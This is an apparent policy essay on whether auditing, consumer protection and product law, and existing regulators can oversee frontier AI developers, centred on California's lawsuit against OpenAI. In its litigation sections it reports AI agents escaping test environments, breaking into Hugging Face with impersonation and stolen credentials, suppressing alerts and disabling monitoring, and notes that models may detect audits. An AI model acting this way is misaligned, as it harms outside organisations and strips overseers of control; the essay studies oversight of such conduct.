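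Platforms are now publishing their 2026 risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the reports so long and legalistic that they helped build an AI tool to search them. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission has classed ChatGPT, which runs on frontier models, as a very large search engine. OpenAI therefore has until the end of December 2026 to meet extra duties, including yearly audits. These audits will cover the service that Europeans use, but probably not a model that OpenAI keeps internal, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

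### What a frontier auditor has to find out

An auditor of hiring software knows in advance what to test for, but an auditor of a frontier model has to begin with a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause a disaster, how the AI model would contribute and which safeguards would have to fail. Testing whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is different from testing whether an agent can copy itself out of its developer's servers. *SB 813* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

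The tests then have to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Bias audits compare averages across many applicants, but for a dangerous ability the average can mislead. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. An auditor who tries once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

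Auditors also have to give the model suitable tools, good instructions and enough time, as a determined attacker would. They need to test it without its safeguards, since thieves or users may be able to remove them cheaply, as researchers did in the influenza experiment. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence than it looks.

Auditors of frontier models need more access than a public chatbot gives them. Alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic published a proposal that would let independent evaluators examine a developer's most capable models, read its latest risk report without redactions and get reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would then state in a published review whether they disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. Anthropic would have to follow the rule itself, which makes the proposal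 more credible but also gave the company an interest in writing terms it could accept. This kind of access mattered in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where investigators learned why the agents acted as they did by reading transcripts that only OpenAI had.

A frontier auditor also has to examine internal deployment and the company's procedures. An auditor who compared OpenAI's records from May and July might have made the connection about the agents' message board that its teams missed. An ordinary auditor could do this part of a frontier audit best, because it requires patience and a right to see the records but little knowledge of how to build an AI model.

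### What carries over

| Part of the audit | In hiring and platform audits | What frontier AI requires | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor has no stake in the client, but the client chooses and pays | Much the same, with fewer auditors to choose from | Yes, along with its weaknesses |
| Access | All relevant data for platforms, but usually not the vendor's model for hiring software | Unreleased models, transcripts and full risk reports | Yes as a legal right, though security has to be tighter |
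| Professional standards | Checks on documents and controls, mostly from accounting | Those checks plus difficult experiments | For company procedures |
| Auditor liability | Fear of it may lead auditors to withhold opinions | Penalties for careless work, with room for honest judgement | Yes, if redesigned |
| Measurements | Impact ratios and compliance with legal duties | Whether a model can do something dangerous, and whether safeguards hold | No |
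| Technical skills | Statistics, law and document review | Cybersecurity, biology and machine learning | Mostly no |
| Timing | Once a year | Checks during training, internal use and after major changes | No |

The rules for auditors therefore carry over to frontier models better than the tests auditors perform. The rules still need changes, and those on liability are the hardest to get right. Business groups told California legislators that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, as members of established professions do. The need for such consequences is clear from a case unrelated to X, in which the British audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. But the European audits suggest that auditors who fear being wrong will avoid the most disputed questions. A sensible rule would punish dishonest or careless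 work but protect auditors who make a careful judgement that a regulator later rejects.

A ban on owning the client's shares is also not enough to make an auditor independent. Anthropic's proposal includes public or pooled funding for evaluators so they would not depend on any one developer. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded audit bodies and compulsory rotation of audit firms. Rotation might have made little difference to X, which changed auditors willingly. A regulator could prevent that kind of switch by choosing the auditor itself, or could at least require the platform to justify it.

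Local Law 144 helped create a business in bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 firms that had carried out audits under the law. These firms have some experience with auditing contracts, data requests and reluctant clients. They could also join a lobby for stricter rules, and the climate evidence suggests such a lobby is useful. But they would have to hire different people to test whether a model can hack into a power station.

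The hiring audits also offer some lessons about publication that would be easy to apply to frontier models. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive, a standard format and a requirement to keep old reports, after finding that some new audits had replaced earlier ones at the same web address. An archive of frontier audits would let officials see whether a developer had dropped a test without announcing it, even if much of the detail had to stay confidential.

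### What legislators are building

California legislators tried for years to require AI audits. Early versions of SB 53 and of a 2025 law on companion chatbots required them, but the final laws did not. In July 2026, an Assembly committee reported that California had still not enacted an audit requirement. It thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit, what standards they should use, and how to keep them independent and accountable. Business groups had described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent".

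Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and stays free of the audited company's control. Companies may pay for their own assessments at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations for failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

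Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The bill would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing and protect whistleblowers inside audit firms, according to a CalMatters summary.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer that does can tell a court about the audit if it is sued over harm from its AI, but the court doesn't have to treat the audit as proof of care. The law gives auditors no right to see a developer's models or records. Some of its criteria refer to a model "in operation", so it is unclear whether they cover models still in testing. The agency must also follow existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, which will make reports easier to compare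 but could lead California to copy the accounting methods that worked poorly on European platforms.

An earlier draft would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI. In the final version, the agency mainly sets rules for auditors, while working groups help identify standards. California may therefore approve auditors before there is agreement on what makes a frontier model safe.

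Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit and must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. State officials can obtain the full report, and the public gets a summary.

Compliance is a limited test, however, because SB 315 largely follows SB 53, which lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. If a company sets a threshold too high, an auditor could still truthfully confirm that it had followed its plan. EY's use of Meta's definitions shows how easily this happens, and an Illinois auditor will have the same problem unless officials or professional bodies specify what a good plan contains. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a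 year by federally licensed organisations, which would also assess whether the developer's plan was adequate.

California's frontier law, SB 53, depends on this kind of checking. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. They conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed a developer's safety framework must be, to affect how the state manages risk for years. Auditors need that detail too, because a promise only to test for dangerous abilities gives them almost nothing to check. They can find out whether a company kept its word if it names the tests,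 the result that would delay a release and the person who decides.

The new California laws give the stepping-stone claim some support. They cover AI in general, so auditors of hiring tools and auditors of frontier models may end up on the same register, under the same conflict-of-interest rules. Earlier fights over auditing chatbots and automated decisions also helped show legislators that AI auditing barely existed as a profession. But SB 53's supporters wanted frontier audits too, and McNerney's office says SB 813 follows a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. So California might well have built the same system without the bills on present harms.

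### Could a weak audit be worse than none?

An audit that could not have found a danger may still reassure people. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its bias audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not show how many applicants were in each group. Another problem was that one auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

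A clean result should reassure officials only as much as the test deserves. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect the ability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

New York's officials found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. If an audit caught only 1 in 17 problems, a clean result would lower the chance of a problem only from 10% to about 9.5%. The audit does harm if a developer or government treats that 9.5% as 1% and removes a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

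Defenders of early audits can reply that even poor ones reveal information that would otherwise stay hidden. Albert, who is very critical of the European audits, accepts that they give some basic view of how platforms try to comply. Holznagel learned from one that Facebook treats a user as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content only from the seventh violation in a year. Publishing audits also lets other people find mistakes in them. The Comptroller's staff could recheck the city's work because the reports were public, and Gerchick and colleagues could estimate the effect of missing data because the law required employers to disclose how much was missing.

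This is a good reply for hiring software but a weaker one for frontier models. A developer can't safely publish the details of a biological weapons test or an unfixed security flaw, so many fewer people could spot a bad audit. A public body with full access would have to repeat some of the tests itself, much as the Comptroller's staff did with the city's reviews. It would also have to work faster than the Comptroller, whose findings came almost two and a half years after enforcement began.

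Legislators could also reduce false assurance by requiring frontier auditors to state at the top of each report which models they tested, how much time and computing power they used, and what the company did not let them see. EY's report on YouTube disclosed that it gave no assurance about the algorithms, but it did so on page 7, under "Inherent limitations".

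## Can consumer, privacy and product law be enforced against frontier developers?

An auditor can report a failing but usually cannot make the company correct it. Courts and some regulators can, and they have already used consumer, privacy and product laws against AI companies. Most of those laws are much older than chatbots.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's main consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any models and algorithms it had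 developed from users' pictures.

The FTC obtained the same remedy in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. In 2023 it obtained the remedy again from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in the case that most resembles one about AI safety. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, and the FTC accused the company of using it without taking reasonable steps to prevent such harm. The FTC also barred Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for surveillance.

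Deletion would be a severe penalty for a frontier developer. But all three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose it on a company that contested it. The remedy is also poorly matched to catastrophic risk, because it has mostly depended on how a company obtained its data. A developer that trained a dangerous model entirely on lawfully obtained data would not have to delete it on that ground, and deletion can't recover a copy that someone has already stolen.

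The legal definition of unfairness includes practices "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh, so the FTC could in principle act before a model hurts anyone. Whether it would do so depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI plan.

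### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

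The punishment was slower and less durable. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, almost 21 months after its first order, and told it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

Italy's emergency order is good evidence that a regulator that deals with present harms can act quickly against a general-purpose model. The authority did the same in January 2025, when it restricted DeepSeek's chatbot two days after announcing that it had asked the company for information. But OpenAI could still train and test models elsewhere during the weeks when Italians couldn't use ChatGPT. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no public users, so a similar order would have done little about it.

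### Chatbot deaths and defective products

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users of its dangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

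The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI that August. Many others followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints in California's courts before adding four more in October 2026. Many of these cases are now proceeding together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs usually combine several legal theories. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, and demands a jury trial.

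California's test for defective design could help people harmed by a frontier model. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps when the company holds nearly all the evidence about how the product works. But strict product liability generally requires a company to have supplied the product to someone, so it fits internal deployment poorly. If an agent escaped and harmed someone outside the company, the victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer had been careless.

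These cases can change a company's behaviour before a court rules. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed the suit over the teenager's suicide with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and thought the company was working urgently on changes. OpenAI had a strong reason to make changes because millions of parents could understand the complaint.

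State governments have since brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026 on ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits using the same outside counsel. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially to parents. The suits also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents.

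Iowa's claim is a small, direct example of what the stepping-stone claim predicts. Within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, lawyers suing over chatbots and children had included the company's handling of unreleased models in the same petition.

### California's case

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face "was entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. This theory blames the company's decisions, so the state doesn't have to prove anything about the agents' intent.

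According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua also reports an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI may have concealed some, but different definitions could also explain part of the gap, because an agent that briefly leaves its test environment may count as a loss of control even if it affects nobody outside. Apparently none of the incidents killed or injured anyone, so OpenAI would not have had to report any of them under SB 53's loss-of-control category.

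*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply. The company says that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. It also says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. These steps could persuade a judge that an order is less necessary, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

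The state claims unfair competition under section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and public nuisance under section 3494 of the Civil Code. Section 17200 covers three kinds of practice, and the state needs to prove only one. The allegations in the table come from a summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The last column lists defences OpenAI could plausibly raise.

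| Claim | What the state must prove | What it alleges | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law | It created a public nuisance | There was no nuisance |
| Fraudulent practice | The public was likely to be deceived | OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, and its agents used impersonation and stolen credentials | The statements were too general to mislead anyone |
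| Unfair practice | Courts use several tests, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness | OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match | The research is valuable and the harm was small |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that many people share, which OpenAI helped to cause | Break-ins obstructed the use of property, and unsafe testing endangers anyone with a connected device | A few break-ins did not affect the public at large |

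The claim about misleading statements is probably the easiest for the state to prove. A court can compare OpenAI's promises of strict containment and constant oversight with its records from May to July without deciding how safe an AI laboratory should be. The state also doesn't need to find a customer who relied on the promises and lost money. The claim about unfairness would set a more useful precedent for catastrophic risk because it concerns the testing itself, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards were adequate.

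OpenAI's best defense to the nuisance claim may be that the damage was limited. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. California needs to persuade the court that the relevant danger is much wider. It can point to OpenAI's later findings. Boone reports that the company disclosed in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

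### What the state could win

California wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance by removing its cause, pay civil penalties, surrender profits, and return any money or property it gained unlawfully.

The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be small:

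80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million people who received it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts counted this way in a case about pelvic mesh implants, treating each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading brochures and other marketing materials as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties.

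The lawyers on the OpenAI complaint come from consumer protection. Nicklas Akers, the most senior of them after Bonta, has long led the Consumer Protection Section of the California Attorney General's Office, and Stacey Schesser has supervised its privacy work. The section handled the Johnson & Johnson case and has enforced California's privacy law against companies such as Sephora. The office has also sued Meta and TikTok over harm to young users. Such cases gave its lawyers practice in obtaining internal documents from large technology companies and comparing them with public promises.

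Bonta's office also knew OpenAI already. Using its power to protect charitable assets, it had spent a year and a half examining the company's restructuring plans and had obtained concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office opened its formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later.

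### Old law where the new law did not apply

California officials had decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but the attorney general could still investigate and sue under the state's unfair competition law, which dates from the 1930s, or its 1872 nuisance statute. Neither law is limited to a list of AI incidents, so an incident below SB 53's threshold could still fall under either one.

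This is some of the best evidence so far for the stepping-stone claim. The state used its consumer protection powers and experienced staff against a frontier developer over a model it had never released, without needing a new law or agency. A government without this kind of consumer protection office would have had only SB 53, which didn't apply.

But the evidence supports broad laws more than rules on particular uses of AI. A statute on hiring software would have given Bonta no power over OpenAI's tests, however long his staff had enforced it. Someone preparing for catastrophic risk could reasonably conclude from this case that a state should fund its general consumer lawyers and keep their powers broad, but the case is much weaker support for another statute on chatbots or lenders.

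The older laws also couldn't replace SB 53. They don't require companies to report incidents, and the state opened its investigation only after OpenAI and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. If both companies had kept quiet, Bonta would have had the power to sue but no reason to suspect anything. SB 53 also allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation by a large frontier developer, compared with a maximum of $2,500 for one violation of the unfair competition law.

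OpenAI could argue in its defence that, in passing SB 53, legislators considered frontier AI, chose which duties to impose and left this conduct alone. California does recognise a "safe harbour" of this sort, but the state's supreme court held in a 1999 case between two phone companies that a statute protects conduct only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the lawsuit. The lack of a requirement to report an escaped agent does not amount to permission to let agents escape.

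### A suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups asked the same court for much more. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Their only claim is under the unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including the pursuit of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself.

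The groups rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". Such warnings make it hard for a company to claim it was unaware of the danger. They don't by themselves show that developing AI is unlawful, and the groups still have to connect the risk to a legal duty that each company has broken.

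Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which the unfair competition law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's supreme court held in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. The groups may therefore meet it if they can show such spending apart from the cost of the lawsuit. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, so the main remedy they can win is a court order.

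Even a sympathetic judge might refuse to give that order, because California's courts can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complex economic policy better left to legislators or an agency. Deciding whether five companies may build more capable AI seems to require that, but deciding whether one of them told the truth about its monitoring does not. California's narrower case therefore has a better chance of setting a precedent that other states can use.

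General law can also work against caution. In September 2026 other plaintiffs brought an antitrust case accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such an agreement could harm paying subscribers. Four of the five companies are thus being sued both to make them stop and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A legislature could resolve this conflict much more easily than judges hearing the two cases separately, because it could require a slowdown or exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

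### Can a court act in time?

California filed its case almost six months after an OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission. That is fast for public litigation, but it would be far too slow for an agent that could do irreversible damage in a weekend.

Courts can act before a case is decided. In *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe gave notice in April that she would seek an emergency order at a hearing three days later. A government can also ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. In California, if an official shows a reasonable chance of winning under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the public interest outweighs the defendant's. A reply to Vinyas's post suggests that without such an order, the OpenAI case will move too slowly to have any effect.

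California's earlier case against Uber and Lyft shows how even a preliminary injunction can fail. The state and three of its cities sued the companies in May 2020, partly under the unfair competition law, for treating drivers as contractors, and won an injunction that August. An appeal court put the order on hold before it took effect. The court upheld the order in October, but in November voters passed a ballot measure, funded by the companies, that let Uber and Lyft keep treating drivers as contractors. Frontier developers have enough money to try a similar ballot measure.

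A court can act only on the evidence it has. California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI has been unhelpful, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI disputes the general charge of obstruction, and a company may have legitimate reasons to protect security details. The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, since the state can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to compel documents. But if a company can delay for months after a minor incident, it could also delay while a serious danger continues.

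### How far does public nuisance extend?

A public nuisance was traditionally something like a blocked road or a factory that poisoned the air. Lawyers have since brought nuisance claims against makers of lead paint, opioids and other products, with mixed results. California's courts held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Ohio's supreme court rejected opioid nuisance claims in 2024, ruling that a state product liability law barred them.

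California precedents favour Bonta. His case may also avoid the main objection in Oklahoma, where the court stressed that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it. OpenAI was running its own tests on its own systems, so it is more like the owner of a leaking factory than a seller of paint. The other states suing OpenAI over its public chatbot can't make that comparison so easily. If state courts disagree, one state could impose a duty on developers to contain their agents while another does not, even though the agents can attack computers in both.

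Nuisance law suits catastrophic risk unusually well in one respect, because a court can order someone to remove a hazard before it injures more people. The money in the lead paint case was for making homes safe, so it could protect children who had not yet been poisoned. But local governments first sued in 2000, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million only in 2019.

### Harm too large to pay for

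Product liability and negligence law work mainly through compensation, which gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. That incentive weakens when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a $20 billion safeguard would cut that chance from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent an expected $50 billion of damage, so society should want it. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $2.5 billion. A developer that considered only its liability would not buy the safeguard.

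Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers covered the full loss and charged safer laboratories less. But in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Lawsuits over ordinary harms can still reduce catastrophic risk if the same carelessness causes both. A developer that improves its monitoring because it fears another suit like California's is also more likely to notice a dangerous agent. Such lawsuits do little about a danger that causes no smaller harms first. Orders that change how companies work are therefore more valuable for preventing catastrophe than damages.

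No court had ruled on California's claims or those of Public Citizen's coalition by early December 2026. If California wins, the judge will need to say what safe testing requires, and someone will have to check that OpenAI complies. Vinyas considers California's requested order somewhat underspecified. Some other states have been more precise, and at least one wants OpenAI to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards. In California, a court could issue such an order before the state has decided which AI auditors are qualified, because its new law gives it until 2028 to do so.

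## Does expertise move from existing regulators to frontier oversight?

Officials who work on present AI harms develop only some of the expertise that frontier oversight needs. California's consumer lawyers, for example, could sue OpenAI over a model it had never released, but they couldn't have tested that model themselves.

### Four kinds of expertise

A government that suspects a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent needs a chemist to identify the steps where amateurs normally fail and an evaluator to draw out the model's full ability at those steps. It also needs someone to run the test on computers that spies can't reach and decide who may see the result. If the developer won't hand over the model or fix the problem, lawyers and investigators have to force it to.

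| Expertise | What work on present harms teaches | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a sector | How banks, hospitals or employers work, and whom to call there | Weapons science and the workings of an AI laboratory |
| Legal and investigative skill | Demanding records, questioning staff, comparing promises with conduct, defending an order in court | Little, apart from knowing what to ask for |
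| Technical evaluation | Some statistics and software testing | Eliciting dangerous abilities, testing agents and their safeguards |
| Secure handling of findings | Protecting personal data and trade secrets | Security clearances, isolated computers, results that would help an attacker |

Sector knowledge helped officials identify which industries to warn in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a jump in hacking ability. IFP, a Washington think tank, recounts that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve quickly called bank chiefs to a meeting. Both institutions already knew the banks and had the standing to summon their leaders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other essential services, also needed to study the threat, but it still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

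Government expertise in weapons comes from outside AI regulation. IFP expects the American testing centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Companies also supply some of the expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI published through a partnership with the centre. The test is meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a government that relies on such tests also needs enough expertise of its own to check them.

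Frontier oversight needs to keep dangerous findings secret, which security agencies know how to do, and to decide what the public should learn, which consumer and safety regulators have more practice at. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the American testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The letter came weeks after an executive order on advanced AI that gave tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, among others. There are good reasons to withhold a working attack method, but they don't justify withholding every result.

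### Where the new bodies found their people

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI, modelled on the one that had bought COVID-19 vaccines. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started in June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its parent department reports that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

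Few of the AI Security Institute's leaders seem to have come from regulators. Its interim director in mid-2026 was the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's description of its people mentions OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford University, the prime minister's office and GCHQ, but no privacy, consumer or equality regulator. The description is partly a recruitment pitch and may omit junior staff who came from one, but the institute evidently didn't depend on them.

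The American institute began at about the same time inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone. By April 2024 the Commerce Department had named seven leaders, none of whom came directly from a regulator of present harms. One of them, Elham Tabassi, the institute's first chief technology officer, had led NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that covers unfair bias and privacy as well as safety. Tabassi's appointment did bring expertise from present-harm work to frontier testing, but that expertise was in measurement and standards, not enforcement.

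The centre has struggled to keep its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director to run the centre as well (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, while critics worry that officials might soften its findings.

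The EU built its AI Office mostly from people it already had. The European Commission formed the office in 2024 around the directorate that had drafted the AI Act, whose head, Lucilla Sioli, took charge. These officials knew the law thoroughly but had not spent years enforcing it, because it was only then coming into force. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists, and many of them promote AI or coordinate policy. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. The office is part of the Commission department that enforces the Digital Services Act, which also employs investigators with experience of large platforms. There is no public count of how many of them have moved to the AI Office.

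Germany offers the clearest case of transfer. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI security institute, which for now has no separate organisation. According to LawAI, the institute draws on existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security for security, and at the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks, for safety. The government said in early August, only about two months after the decision, that this "nucleus" was already operating. But the work it described was mainly technical exchange with foreign partners, which is much easier to start than testing an unreleased model.

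| Body | Origin | Early staffing | Latest staffing | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce outside the regulators, 2023 | One frontier researcher in its department | More than 100 technical staff | £100m to start, now £66m a year |
| US centre (CAISSI) | New unit in a standards agency, 2023–24 | Seven named leaders | "Tiny", according to ABC News | About $10m a year |
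| EU AI Office | The Commission's own AI directorate, 2024 | More than 140 planned for the whole office | 36 in the evaluation unit | Part of the Commission's budget |
| German institute | Two existing regulators, 2026 | No public figure | No public figure | €60m to €75m or more a year proposed |

The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one. IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding closer to $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and a version able to do everything the government has assigned it would cost up to $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP assumes a full cost of about $350,000 per employee. At that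 rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing power or outside contractors.

### Were the older regulators necessary?

Britain's experience suggests that frontier oversight does not have to draw its expertise from existing regulators. In about three years, the government went from one frontier researcher to an institute that developers and other governments take seriously, without first training its staff on biased hiring software or privacy complaints. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. A government that wants people who can test frontier models can hire them from companies and universities.

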